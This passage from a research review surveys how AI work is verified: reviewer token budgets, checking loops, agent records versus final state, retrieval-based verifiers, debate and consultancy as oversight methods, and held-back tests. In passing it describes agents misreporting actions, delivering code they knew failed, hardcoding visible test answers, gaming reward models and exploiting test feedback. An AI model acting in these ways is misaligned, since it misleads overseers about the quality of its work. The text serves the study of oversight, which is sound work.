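The researchers also varied how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the reviewer could use. They measured how many known problems it found, using problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the severe problems. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, the match between the reviewer's confidence and how often it was right. Small budgets hurt more when the code came from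 a model than when it came from a person. The test is biased because it includes only problems that an AI reviewer had already found. It also gives no credit for new discoveries, so it may understate what a bigger budget can do.

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code in daily use. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity between these two rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on its own model's work. However, the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made and don't measure the errors it missed.

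### What one recalculation step contributed

An agent system that runs checks usually differs from a bare model in many other ways, so its overall improvement is little evidence of how much the checks contribute. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) separates the contributions of these differences for Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Leni's maker produced the evaluation.

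The clearest results come from 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 80.25% of them, according to a public leaderboard. Leni uses the same model, and its prompts and surrounding software raised the figure to 89.75%. Adding a recalculation loop raised it to 91.25%, so the loop accounted for 1.5 of the 11 points gained, or six tasks.

In the loop, Claude edits the workbook, then LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates every formula. Separate code reads the values back, and a small model trained for the purpose compares them with the request. If the model flags a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it and the comparison runs again, for up to two rounds.

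The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. The small model flagged eight workbooks, all of them wrong, and Claude repaired six. It approved the other 32 wrong workbooks along with all 357 correct ones. Its approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 and raised the probability that a workbook was correct from 0.90 to 0.92. Dastidar gives a formula for what such a loop adds:

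gain = (share wrong × share caught × share fixed) − (share right × false alarm rate × share of false alarms that cause damage)

Here the first part is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or the 1.5 points, and the second is zero because there were no false alarms. Catching and fixing all 32 missed errors would have added eight points, while fixing the two that Claude caught but didn't fix would have added half a point.

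LibreOffice had recalculated the workbooks in all 40 cases, so the small model had the values, but most of the errors still got through. Dastidar had not yet worked out why. Many of the formulas may have been the wrong ones, in which case recalculating them would produce the same wrong numbers. In a single further run, Claude took over the comparison from the small model and judged values from its own workbooks, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. The small model was both separate from the generator and specially trained, so this run can't show which of the two mattered.

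### The agent's record and the final state

An agent's record of its tool calls and comments can conflict with the final state, meaning the files, database entries and settings it leaves behind. *Veritas* gives priority to the state when both bear on a requirement, because the record is the easiest evidence to fake. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. A record that was accurate when written can also be out of date if a later command overwrote an earlier result.

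In the Terminal-Bench comparison described earlier, Sun and colleagues' verifier, which inspected the final environment, beat a transcript-scoring method by six tasks out of 36. Part of that gap may come from the model, because the transcript method's developers had reported a result only about two tasks behind the verifier's, using a different model and a finer way of scoring.

Inspecting the final state can also expose errors that the official tests miss. In one task, the agent had to write fast code for a standard matrix calculation. The official correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. The verifier ran the delivered code on 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix, with entries of very different magnitudes, on which the code violated the task's stated condition. The agent had found a similar failure in its own testing but delivered the code anyway and received full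 marks.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, studied agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. Their verifier, VeriCUA, first searches the device for the relevant app's data, then lists requirements and checks each one with screenshots, file reads or database queries. They compared it with a model given only the instruction and the last screenshot, and with a checking program that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, counting VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

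| Test environment | Last screenshot | Generated program | VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone apps | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 18% |
| Desktop programs | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 22% |
| Scientific software | 2.4 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 30% |

The generated program did only slightly better than the screenshot judge, although on the phone it had full access to the device. A model wrote the program without first inspecting the app, and programs written that way can query the wrong place. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The screenshot judge and the generated program both accepted the work, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

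A separate comparison better isolates the effect of access. When VeriCUA could use only the screen on the Android tasks, it reached a decision in 45% of cases. Adding file and database reads raised this to 82%, while the number of false acceptances stayed at three. Every additional correct decision relied on something VeriCUA had read from storage.

VeriCUA's advantage was smaller when it had only recordings. On 1,019 recorded runs, it agreed with human labels 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the same model reading each recording once. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, reached 89.7% with a single reading. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA raised the original model's accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%, but the gain was only about three points on a measure that gives successes and failures equal weight. When nobody can query the device any more, using a more capable model can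 help as much as searching the recording more thoroughly.

The final state can also lack evidence that a verifier needs. If a user asks an agent to consult a bank account before writing a report, the finished report may look the same whether or not the agent did so. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that searches both the record and the state. In one example, an agent's saved report gave a total of 1,147 dollars for Amazon purchases, but the account data in the record added up to 1,832 dollars, a mismatch that a verifier could find only by comparing the two. When the researchers removed Sauron's access to the record, its F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Their test set included many planted faults that only the record could reveal, so the loss might be smaller on ordinary work.

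Having both sources was not enough for every verifier. The researchers gave the full record to Gandalf, an existing verifier that inspects the final state. They planted cases in which the agent's claims contradicted the state and paired each with a clean version. Gandalf flagged the clean versions 27 percentage points more often than the faulty ones, while Sauron flagged the faulty versions 90 points more often than the clean ones. A model has to compare the two sources to notice a conflict, and Sauron requires it to check each claim against a cited source before the claim can support a verdict.

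Better evidence did not resolve disagreements about what the requirements meant. Sauron's verdicts differed from those of human judges on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these differences were about how to read the criterion rather than about the facts.

### What evidence-gathering verifiers gain and cost

A verifier of this kind can help even when the generator had access to the same evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the verifier the same model, tools and source files as the generator. The generator made ten attempts at each piece of office work, such as a report or spreadsheet. One part of the verifier then checked the claims on which the attempts disagreed, and another looked for evidence against claims that all ten shared.

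On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's ten attempts often all agreed on a value, but 34% of those unanimous values were wrong. Voting could not have corrected these errors because no attempt contained a different value. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. In a worked example, every attempt labels a revenue figure as dollars, but the source file gives it in euros. The generator could have opened that file and checked the currency at any point.

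Across five benchmarks, selecting an attempt this way raised average scores by just over four points compared with a single attempt. Letting the verifier revise the selected work raised the gain to a little over six points. A verifier with the same access but without these instructions on what to look for achieved about half of the selection gain.

Verifying work before it is finished can bring larger gains. Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to a working agent, so the agent received counterexamples before it finished.

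| Benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym, finding software flaws | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to reveal. The verifier found the error by working through the mathematics instead, and the agent then corrected it.

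The verifier made the work take about ten times as long. The researchers ran each task once in each condition. They did not give the plain agent the extra time, so some of the gain may come from additional computation of any kind. On recordings, VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. On a live phone, it used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program. Searching selectively can lower the cost. Sauron cost 23% less than Gandalf with the same model because it retrieved only the parts of the record and state that each criterion required.

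### When a verifier should abstain

Sometimes a verifier cannot get the evidence that would settle a question. In one Terminal-Bench task, checking the result required running an image-processing model that the verifier's environment could not run. In such cases, the verifier built by Sun and colleagues marks the requirement as unverified. It also never counts a crashed or unfinished check as a pass.

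These rules keep a missing check from counting as approval, but they cannot prevent a mistaken check. This verifier chose badly on six tasks, and only two of them involved checks it could not run. In two others, it approved failing work because it used files the agent had produced as the standard of correctness. In the remaining two, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally.

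How much an abstention matters depends on what happens to the undecided work. When VeriCUA made a decision, it was right 89% to 95% of the time, but it left 18% to 30% of cases undecided. A developer choosing examples to train another model can discard the undecided ones and lose only some good examples, but a customer waiting for a repaired workbook needs someone to review it. An abstention is more useful to the reviewer if it identifies the missing evidence. In Afoud and Wu's design, for example, an agent that exhausts its attempts returns the level of the check that failed and the evidence inspected.

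Some systems fall back on a weaker verdict when they cannot settle a case, which hides the gap in evidence. On recorded web tasks, VeriCUA could not settle 23% of cases, and for those it used a judgment the model had made from a single reading of the record before investigating. Those verdicts have no more support than any other reading of the record, so users need to be able to tell them apart from the verdicts VeriCUA checked.

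## What do outside sources and human labels add?

A verifier that runs a program or inspects a file gets information about the work and the machine it runs on. These checks can't show whether a biography gives the right birthplace or whether a contract quotes the current law. The verifier needs a document or database that contains the answer, or a person who knows it. It can consult such a source during the check, or people can train the information into its weights beforehand.

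### How retrieval supplies a missing fact

Suppose a model writes a company profile and lists as the current chief executive someone who resigned last week. Neither the profile nor the model's weights reflect the change, so rereading can't reveal the error. A verifier with retrieval turns the claim into a search query, picks the most relevant passages from the results, and compares them with the claim. The passages may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. A contradiction is new evidence because it comes from a page the generator never had.

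*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested how much one missing document can matter. Models were given questions that require combining facts from several passages, such as where the director of a film was born, with one of the necessary passages removed. A verifier trained to notice the gap wrote a search query, and the system added the top three results. Average accuracy across three generators and three sets of questions rose from 44.9% to 85.8%. Models in the comparison condition could not search, so the gain shows the value of the passage but not that a verifier would use a search engine better than the generator would.

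### Critique with and without a search engine

An early experiment in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of searching from the effect of critique. A model answered a factual question, searched Google for evidence about its answer, wrote a critique and revised, for up to three rounds. In another condition, the model followed the same prompts but wrote the "evidence" itself. The experiment used 500 questions from each of three collections and scored answers by F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer.

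| Change in average F1 (points) | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Critique without search | −0.03 | +2.3 |
| Critique with search | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| Critique with search, applied only to answers that the key marks wrong | +10.3 | +12.4 |

Most of the improvement required the search engine. ChatGPT's smaller gain without it must have come from extra computation or from knowledge the model had not used the first time. The last row uses the answer key to protect correct answers from revision. It scores almost five points higher than the ordinary method, which suggests how much that method lost by changing correct answers.

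The main comparison is unfair by Kamoi and colleagues' standard, because the first attempt could have used Google too. Gou and colleagues also ran a version that meets this objection, applying their critique to answers from ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it composes its answer. ChatGPT's average F1 rose from 61.6 to 68.0, so a second round of searching helped even a model that had already searched. However, most of this gain came from one collection, TriviaQA, where searching had made the first answers worse. ChatGPT scored 79.2 there by reasoning without a search, 69.8 with ReAct, and 81.8 with ReAct followed by the critique.

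### Agents that grade their own memories

A wrong approval does more damage if a system stores it and relies on it later. Some agents improve without retraining by saving each task with their answer and a grade, then looking up similar cases when a new task arrives. Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies the right answer, so the agent often grades itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents approve their own mistakes. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the procedure for deciding which answers were correct differed between them.

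The researchers then tested verifiers on 300 of Claude's memories. Claude had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were correct. It therefore approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in this set, so the 31% figure probably describes a different set.

Each verifier scored every memory, and the researchers used the scores to lower the grades of memories that looked wrong. They never raised a grade or changed an answer. Before this correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

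| Verifier | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's errors | Stored grades' correlation with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Claude argues against the answer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
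| Best possible combination of the three | 0.42 | 0.30 | not reported |
| Verifier that retrieves evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The "best possible combination" weighted each judge using the correct answers, which no working agent could do, and it still fell far short of the verifier with retrieval. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Adding judges did little to remove the mistakes they shared, as with the correlated errors between models described earlier.

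Rescaling the self-grades did not help much either. The researchers used correct answers for a separate set of 50 memories to fit a rule for adjusting each grade. The grades' rank correlation with truth rose from −0.08 to 0.10 at best. Such a rule must give two memories with the same original grade the same adjusted grade, even if one is right and the other wrong.

### The error-independence condition

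Asadolahi and colleagues explain these results with a condition on two errors. Let the truth be 1 for a correct memory and 0 for a wrong one. Then

b = self-grade − truth

ν = verifier's score − truth

A verifier meets the error-independence condition if its score correlates strongly with the truth and its error ν has little correlation with the self-grade's error b. A judge can be fairly accurate overall and still fail the condition if it overrates the same wrong answers as the agent.

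To work out how much a verifier can help, suppose a correction moves every stored grade part of the way towards the verifier's score. Split the verifier's error into a part that repeats the self-grade's error and a remainder:

ν = βb + η

Here β measures how strongly the verifier repeats the agent's mistakes, and η is unrelated to b. If the correction uses the best step size, it reduces the variance of the grades' errors by

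(1 − β)² Var(b)² / [(1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)]

When Var(b) = 1, a perfect verifier, with β = 0 and no remaining error (Var(η) = 0), removes all the variance. If Var(η) is 1 instead, the correction removes half the variance when β is 0, a fifth when β is 0.5, and nothing when β is 1.

Under the formula, a verifier with β = 0.5 still reduces the error, so partial independence gives a partial benefit. This supports a weaker claim than the one Asadolahi and colleagues make, that independence is a necessary condition for correcting the grades.

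The formula also doesn't measure whether the corrected grades rank correct memories above incorrect ones. Suppose 10% of memories are correct and the agent approves half of all memories at random. A verifier that gives every memory the same score would remove 74% of the variance by making all the grades equal, but it can't distinguish one memory from another. The condition therefore also requires a correlation with truth.

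### How close was the retrieved evidence to an answer key?

The verifier with retrieval lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 approved memories. None of the 123 was correct, whereas lowering that many grades at random would have hit about 13 of the 15 correct memories. The verifier missed only six wrong memories, which an answer key would have caught. Correcting the grades with the key raised their correlation with truth to 0.97, compared with 0.81 for retrieval.

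The paper doesn't describe which sources the verifier searched or how often a retrieved passage stated the answer. If most passages did, the verifier was much like a grader with an answer key, and searching messier sources could work much worse. The experiment is good evidence that outside facts can correct errors that other judges miss, but weaker evidence about how well retrieval would work when no page answers the agent's question.

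The paper's appendix argues that the condition "does not rest on a near-oracle verifier", citing a second experiment with a less accurate signal. In that experiment, an agent translated 1,534 questions into SQL database queries. For each question, it looked up the four most similar past cases and their grades. It had approved 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.18. The agent got 32% of new questions wrong when none of the retrieved cases was a wrong query it had approved, and 61% wrong when all four were.

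The correction lowered the grade of a query if it crashed, timed out, gave different results on two runs, returned nothing when an answer was expected, or filtered on a name that did not appear in the question. About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong.

| Agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with self-grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 56.9% |

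The gain of 2.9 points, or about 44 questions, is the average of two runs, which gained 1.9 and 3.9 points. Nearly all of these signals come from executing the query, so the result is evidence for the executable checks in the previous section, not for retrieval.

### Trained verifiers as a delayed channel

People can also supply outside information long before the verifier sees the work, as the mathematicians did when they graded proofs for DeepSeek's verifier. A trained verifier passes on information from the human labels and known answers it was trained on. By the data processing inequality, it can't pass on more information about the world than its training material contained.

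Kwon and colleagues' main experiment shows the effect with little else changing. The generator and the verifier read the same ten passages, which included all the necessary evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as the verifier on 11,500 examples of sound and faulty reasoning steps, built from benchmark questions with known answers. The verifier checked each step and returned a diagnosis and advice.

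| Accuracy | No verification | Generator checks its own steps | Trained verifier checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as generator | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Average of five generators | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

In the first row, the generator and the verifier come from the same original model, so most of the difference between the last two columns must come from training. But the labels were only partly human. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted facts from the passages, planted most of the faults and wrote the feedback. With a smaller model in this role, the trained verifier still helped, but less. Part of the gain also depended on the verifier suggesting how to fix a step. When it only explained what was wrong, accuracy fell by 2 to 7.5 points for the three generators tested.

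This account implies that trained verifiers will be unreliable where their training data lacks the relevant facts or labels. A verifier trained on many payroll functions may recognize a loop that stops a day early, because the same mistake turns up in other companies' code. But it can't determine that this company closes on 5 June unless its training data included the handbook. It may also misjudge kinds of work that nobody labelled, since nothing in its training shows whether the signs of quality it learned still apply.

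New kinds of work can appear even during a single training run, because a generator rewarded by a verifier changes its output to earn higher scores. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding model averaged 50.8 on a group of benchmarks. Training it against a fixed reward model, a verifier that had learned from about 300,000 comparisons between programs, lowered the average to 49.1, while training it on actual test results raised the average to 52.3. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop both to the generator's drift away from the programs the reward model had learned from and to faulty tests behind the original comparisons, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

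A trained verifier can also make improvement look more certain than it is when it both guides the revisions and grades them. Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT revise text using scores from Perspective, a Google service trained on comments that people had rated for toxicity. The share of prompts that produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT revised without the scores, the share rose to 22.3%. But Perspective also graded the revised text, so the result shows that ChatGPT could lower Perspective's toxicity scores and is only indirect evidence that people would find the text less toxic.

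### Judges with a reference answer

Instead of storing human knowledge in a judge's weights, someone can hand the judge a reference answer to compare with the work.

*No Free Labels* tested how much a reference answer helps a judge, using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled and a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. With good references written by people, they agreed with human labels much more often and favoured their own answers less. If a judge would have made the same mistake as the generator, a reference gives it a reason to reject the answer.

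The effect extends to writing, where there is no single right answer. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between pairs of texts with those of 36 experts, and removed parts of the judge's instructions one at a time. Removing the reference text reduced agreement more than removing the scoring criteria or any other part. In one setting, the reference improved agreement by 36%.

Grading against a reference answer still takes judgment. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the question and the reference answer, chose the same grade in 68.7% of cases, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did in 54.2%. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether an answer was correct, and it agreed with people on 92.7% of 300 cases. The reference may not settle whether a partly right answer omits something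 important. The human graders in AMA-Bench also worked from the reference, so their high agreement with the judge doesn't show that the reference was right.

### A critic that chooses what to check

Checking every claim in a text against an outside source takes many searches. An eight-sentence biography, for example, contains about 30 separate claims, and each needs its own search. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of searches with Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), a training method in which a critic chooses which claim to check.

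The generator writes several biographies of a person. For each one, the critic picks a sentence and the claim in it that is most likely false. An external validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, so that the critic can't invent an error, and then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward if the claim is false, and the generator gets it if the claim is true. Both models train on the outcomes, so the critic gets better at finding errors while the generator gets better at avoiding them.

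One check can replace many because a text is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct. Write R(c) = 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. Then

every claim is true exactly when the smallest R(c) is 1

A critic that always picked the weakest claim would make a single check as informative as checking every claim. Suppose one claim in 30 is false. A pass on a randomly chosen claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, but if a critic picks the false claim half the time, the ratio is 2. The critic has no facts that the generator lacks, but it helps by directing the validator's access to the claims most likely to be false.

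Wu and colleagues compared this with checking every claim and with a fixed reward model. FactScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| How Qwen3-8B was trained | FactScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Fixed reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Validator checks every claim | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
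| Critic chooses the claims | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

The critic's method reached a slightly higher score with 5.7 times fewer checks. It used 4.4 times fewer checks for four-sentence biographies and 6.8 times fewer on medical topics. Its lead in score held over three repeated runs with a smaller model, with averages of 0.831 and 0.793. These scores measure agreement with Wikipedia, which also supplied the training signal.

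Training made the critic better at choosing which claims to dispute. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed the true claim that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic disputed the false claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The prayer took place in a church hall.

When the researchers froze the critic instead of training it, the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. In a parallel experiment on code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On biographies, the frozen critic produced a slightly higher FactScore (0.825 against 0.817, with the smaller model), but the generator achieved this by making fewer claims, with 17.8 true claims per biography instead of 21.6.

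### Copied sources, wrong labels and irrelevant results

Several sources may contain only one piece of evidence. If three news sites reprint the same mistaken press release, a verifier that finds all three has no more support for the claim than a verifier that finds one. The generator's error may also come from that press release, if its training data included a copy. The search results then appear to confirm the generator's claim independently, although both come from the same press release.

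A scoring rule can also count a single source several times by mistake. Wu and colleagues describe how a system might split one sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok into seven claims: that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer, that he is a renowned Hong Kong singer, and so on. Six of the seven largely restate one another. Scoring them separately gives one fact six times the weight it should have.

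Human labels can also copy the model's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on evaluation, warns that people who correct a model's labels can start approving them without much checking. Their approval then adds little new information, but anyone who sees a "human-checked" label will treat it as separate evidence. People avoid this problem if they label the work before they see the model's verdict.

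Wrong labels do more harm the more a system relies on them. In an extreme test, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the generator ended up slightly below its starting point (0.607 against 0.619). Ordinary benchmarks have milder faults. Kwon and colleagues could not find a supported line of reasoning to the official answer for 3% to 14% of the questions in three validation sets. When they added 5,300 such examples to the verifier's training data, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A model did the filtering, so some of these questions may have been sound, but the drop in accuracy suggests that many weren't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly argues that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies.

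Retrieval can also fail by returning the wrong passage. CRITIC's search tool kept at most 400 characters from the first web page it found, so an article about a different person with the same name could displace the right one. This may partly explain why searching lowered the scores of ChatGPT's first answers on TriviaQA, many of which the model could get right from memory. *MERMAID* (2026), a fact-checking system, is based on the view that the bottleneck is often how systems search for and combine evidence rather than the models' capability.

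A passage that doesn't mention a claim is evidence against it only if the source would normally include such a fact. RLAC's validator returns only true or false, so it has no separate verdict for a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out. A generator trained on those verdicts may learn to omit facts that are correct but hard to look up.

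## What if the generator, critic and judge know different things?

A source document helps a verifier because it contains a fact about the work. A secret can help a verifier even if it has nothing to do with the work, provided the other party doesn't know it. In the opposite case, a judge knows less than the models it is judging and has to rely on them for information.

### A secret that gives the verifier power

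A clear example comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and links) are different, meaning that renaming the points of one can't turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by listing the new names, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every pair of different graphs.

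Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe a test that the verifier can run anyway:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random and shuffles the names of its points.
2. It sends the shuffled graph to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
3. It does this for several shuffled graphs, with a fresh random choice for each, and accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

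If the graphs are different, each shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. Its chance of getting 20 answers right is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Passing 20 rounds therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about a million in favor of the graphs being different. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the prover may be unable to tell two different graphs apart.

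The verifier's secret is a series of coin tosses, which contain no information about the graphs. The verifier learns something because the prover can work out the tosses only if the graphs differ. As with the factors of 8,051, the gain comes from the prover's computation, which the test turns into evidence the verifier can use.

*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023), a set of lecture notes, explains a version of the test that doesn't need secrecy. Leaving aside graphs with internal symmetries, the two graphs have twice as many relabelled versions between them if they are different as if they are the same. The verifier announces a random rule that assigns a number to every graph, then asks the prover for a relabelled version whose number is zero. One is more likely to exist if the graphs are different, because there are more versions to choose from. With a suitable rule, the prover can succeed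 at least a third of the time if the graphs are different and at most a quarter of the time if they are the same, so repeating the test separates the two cases. The prover sees the whole rule but can't prepare for it, because the verifier picks it after the two graphs are fixed.

### Held-back tests and requirements

Held-back software tests work in a similar way. If a coding agent can see every test of its payroll function, it can write a function that just returns the stored answers for those pay periods. Such a function passes whether or not it can count working days, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent doesn't know which pay periods the tests cover, its function has to handle pay periods in general. Only the choice of test cases has to be secret, as with the verifier's coin tosses. The expected answers may all follow from the original request.

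A held-back requirement, such as the company holiday on 5 June, is different because it contains a fact that the generator needs. A test that includes this date will expose the omission, but the failure is weak evidence about the generator's ability. Giving the generator the handbook at the start makes more sense, unless the developer wants to test whether it asks about holidays.

*Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on training and checking AI systems, calls tests and reference answers "privileged information". It contrasts them with "auxiliary information", such as a critique, which someone can produce from the problem and solution alone. The post assumes that the problem and solution fully determine whether the solution is correct, even if nobody knows how to work this out without the privileged information. That assumption suits a competition mathematics problem with an answer key,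 but not the payroll request, which leaves the holiday unspecified.

### How repeated feedback leaks the secret

A held-back test loses its value as the generator learns about it. Suppose the verifier in the graph test reused the same 20 shuffled graphs and told the prover which answers were wrong. The prover could switch those answers and pass on its second attempt, even if the two original graphs had the same structure.

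A total score can leak nearly as much. Suppose a hidden test has ten yes-or-no questions and the generator receives its score after each attempt. It can change one answer at a time and keep the change if the score rises. After its first attempt and nine such changes, it can get a perfect score on the eleventh, even if it cannot solve any of the questions. If it receives only a pass or fail for the whole test, each failure rules out just one of 1,024 combinations, and guessing takes about 500 attempts on average.

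Repeated attempts weaken a test even if the generator learns nothing from the feedback. The test in the earlier worked example passes 10% of wrong work. If a generator submits ten wrong programs with unrelated errors, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who sees a program that passed but doesn't know about the other nine will overestimate how strongly the pass indicates that the program is correct.

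The developer can write new test cases for each round, or keep one set for a single final check. Giving less feedback also slows the leak, but it makes errors harder to repair. On the Blocksworld puzzles described earlier, GPT-4 solved far more when a program identified the first error in each plan than when the program reported only that the plan was wrong.

Leaking a requirement is usually harmless. If the verifier reports that 5 June is a holiday, the agent can correct the function, which is what the company wants. But if the function then passes a second check on the same pay period, that shows only that the agent used the correction. The function may still miss the company's other closing days.

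### Debate and consultancy

A judge that knows less than the generator can't always look up the missing information. Research on "scalable oversight", or how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has tested whether the systems' own arguments can supply it. One method is debate between two models. Another is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the adviser.

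In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The judge read three rounds of argument and chose between two answers.

| Accuracy | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
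| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading it. Consultancy closed much less of the gap, although the consultant could quote from the same story. For each question, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passages that contradict it, but in a debate the opponent can quote them. The judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants.

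Kenton and colleagues extended this work to nine tasks, some of which gave the judge the same material as the debaters. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate beat both consultancy and an unaided judge for all but the weakest judge model. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but it made only one of four judge models more accurate than it was unaided. It made two others less accurate, including the model that was also used for the debaters.

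When the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they learned almost nothing from its advocacy. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly. Both studies date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest.

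### Debate with nothing hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with newer models and no hidden material. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

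The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
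| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tested the critic's claims, for example by tracing an input that would supposedly break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less when given a critique, and tended to summarize it instead.

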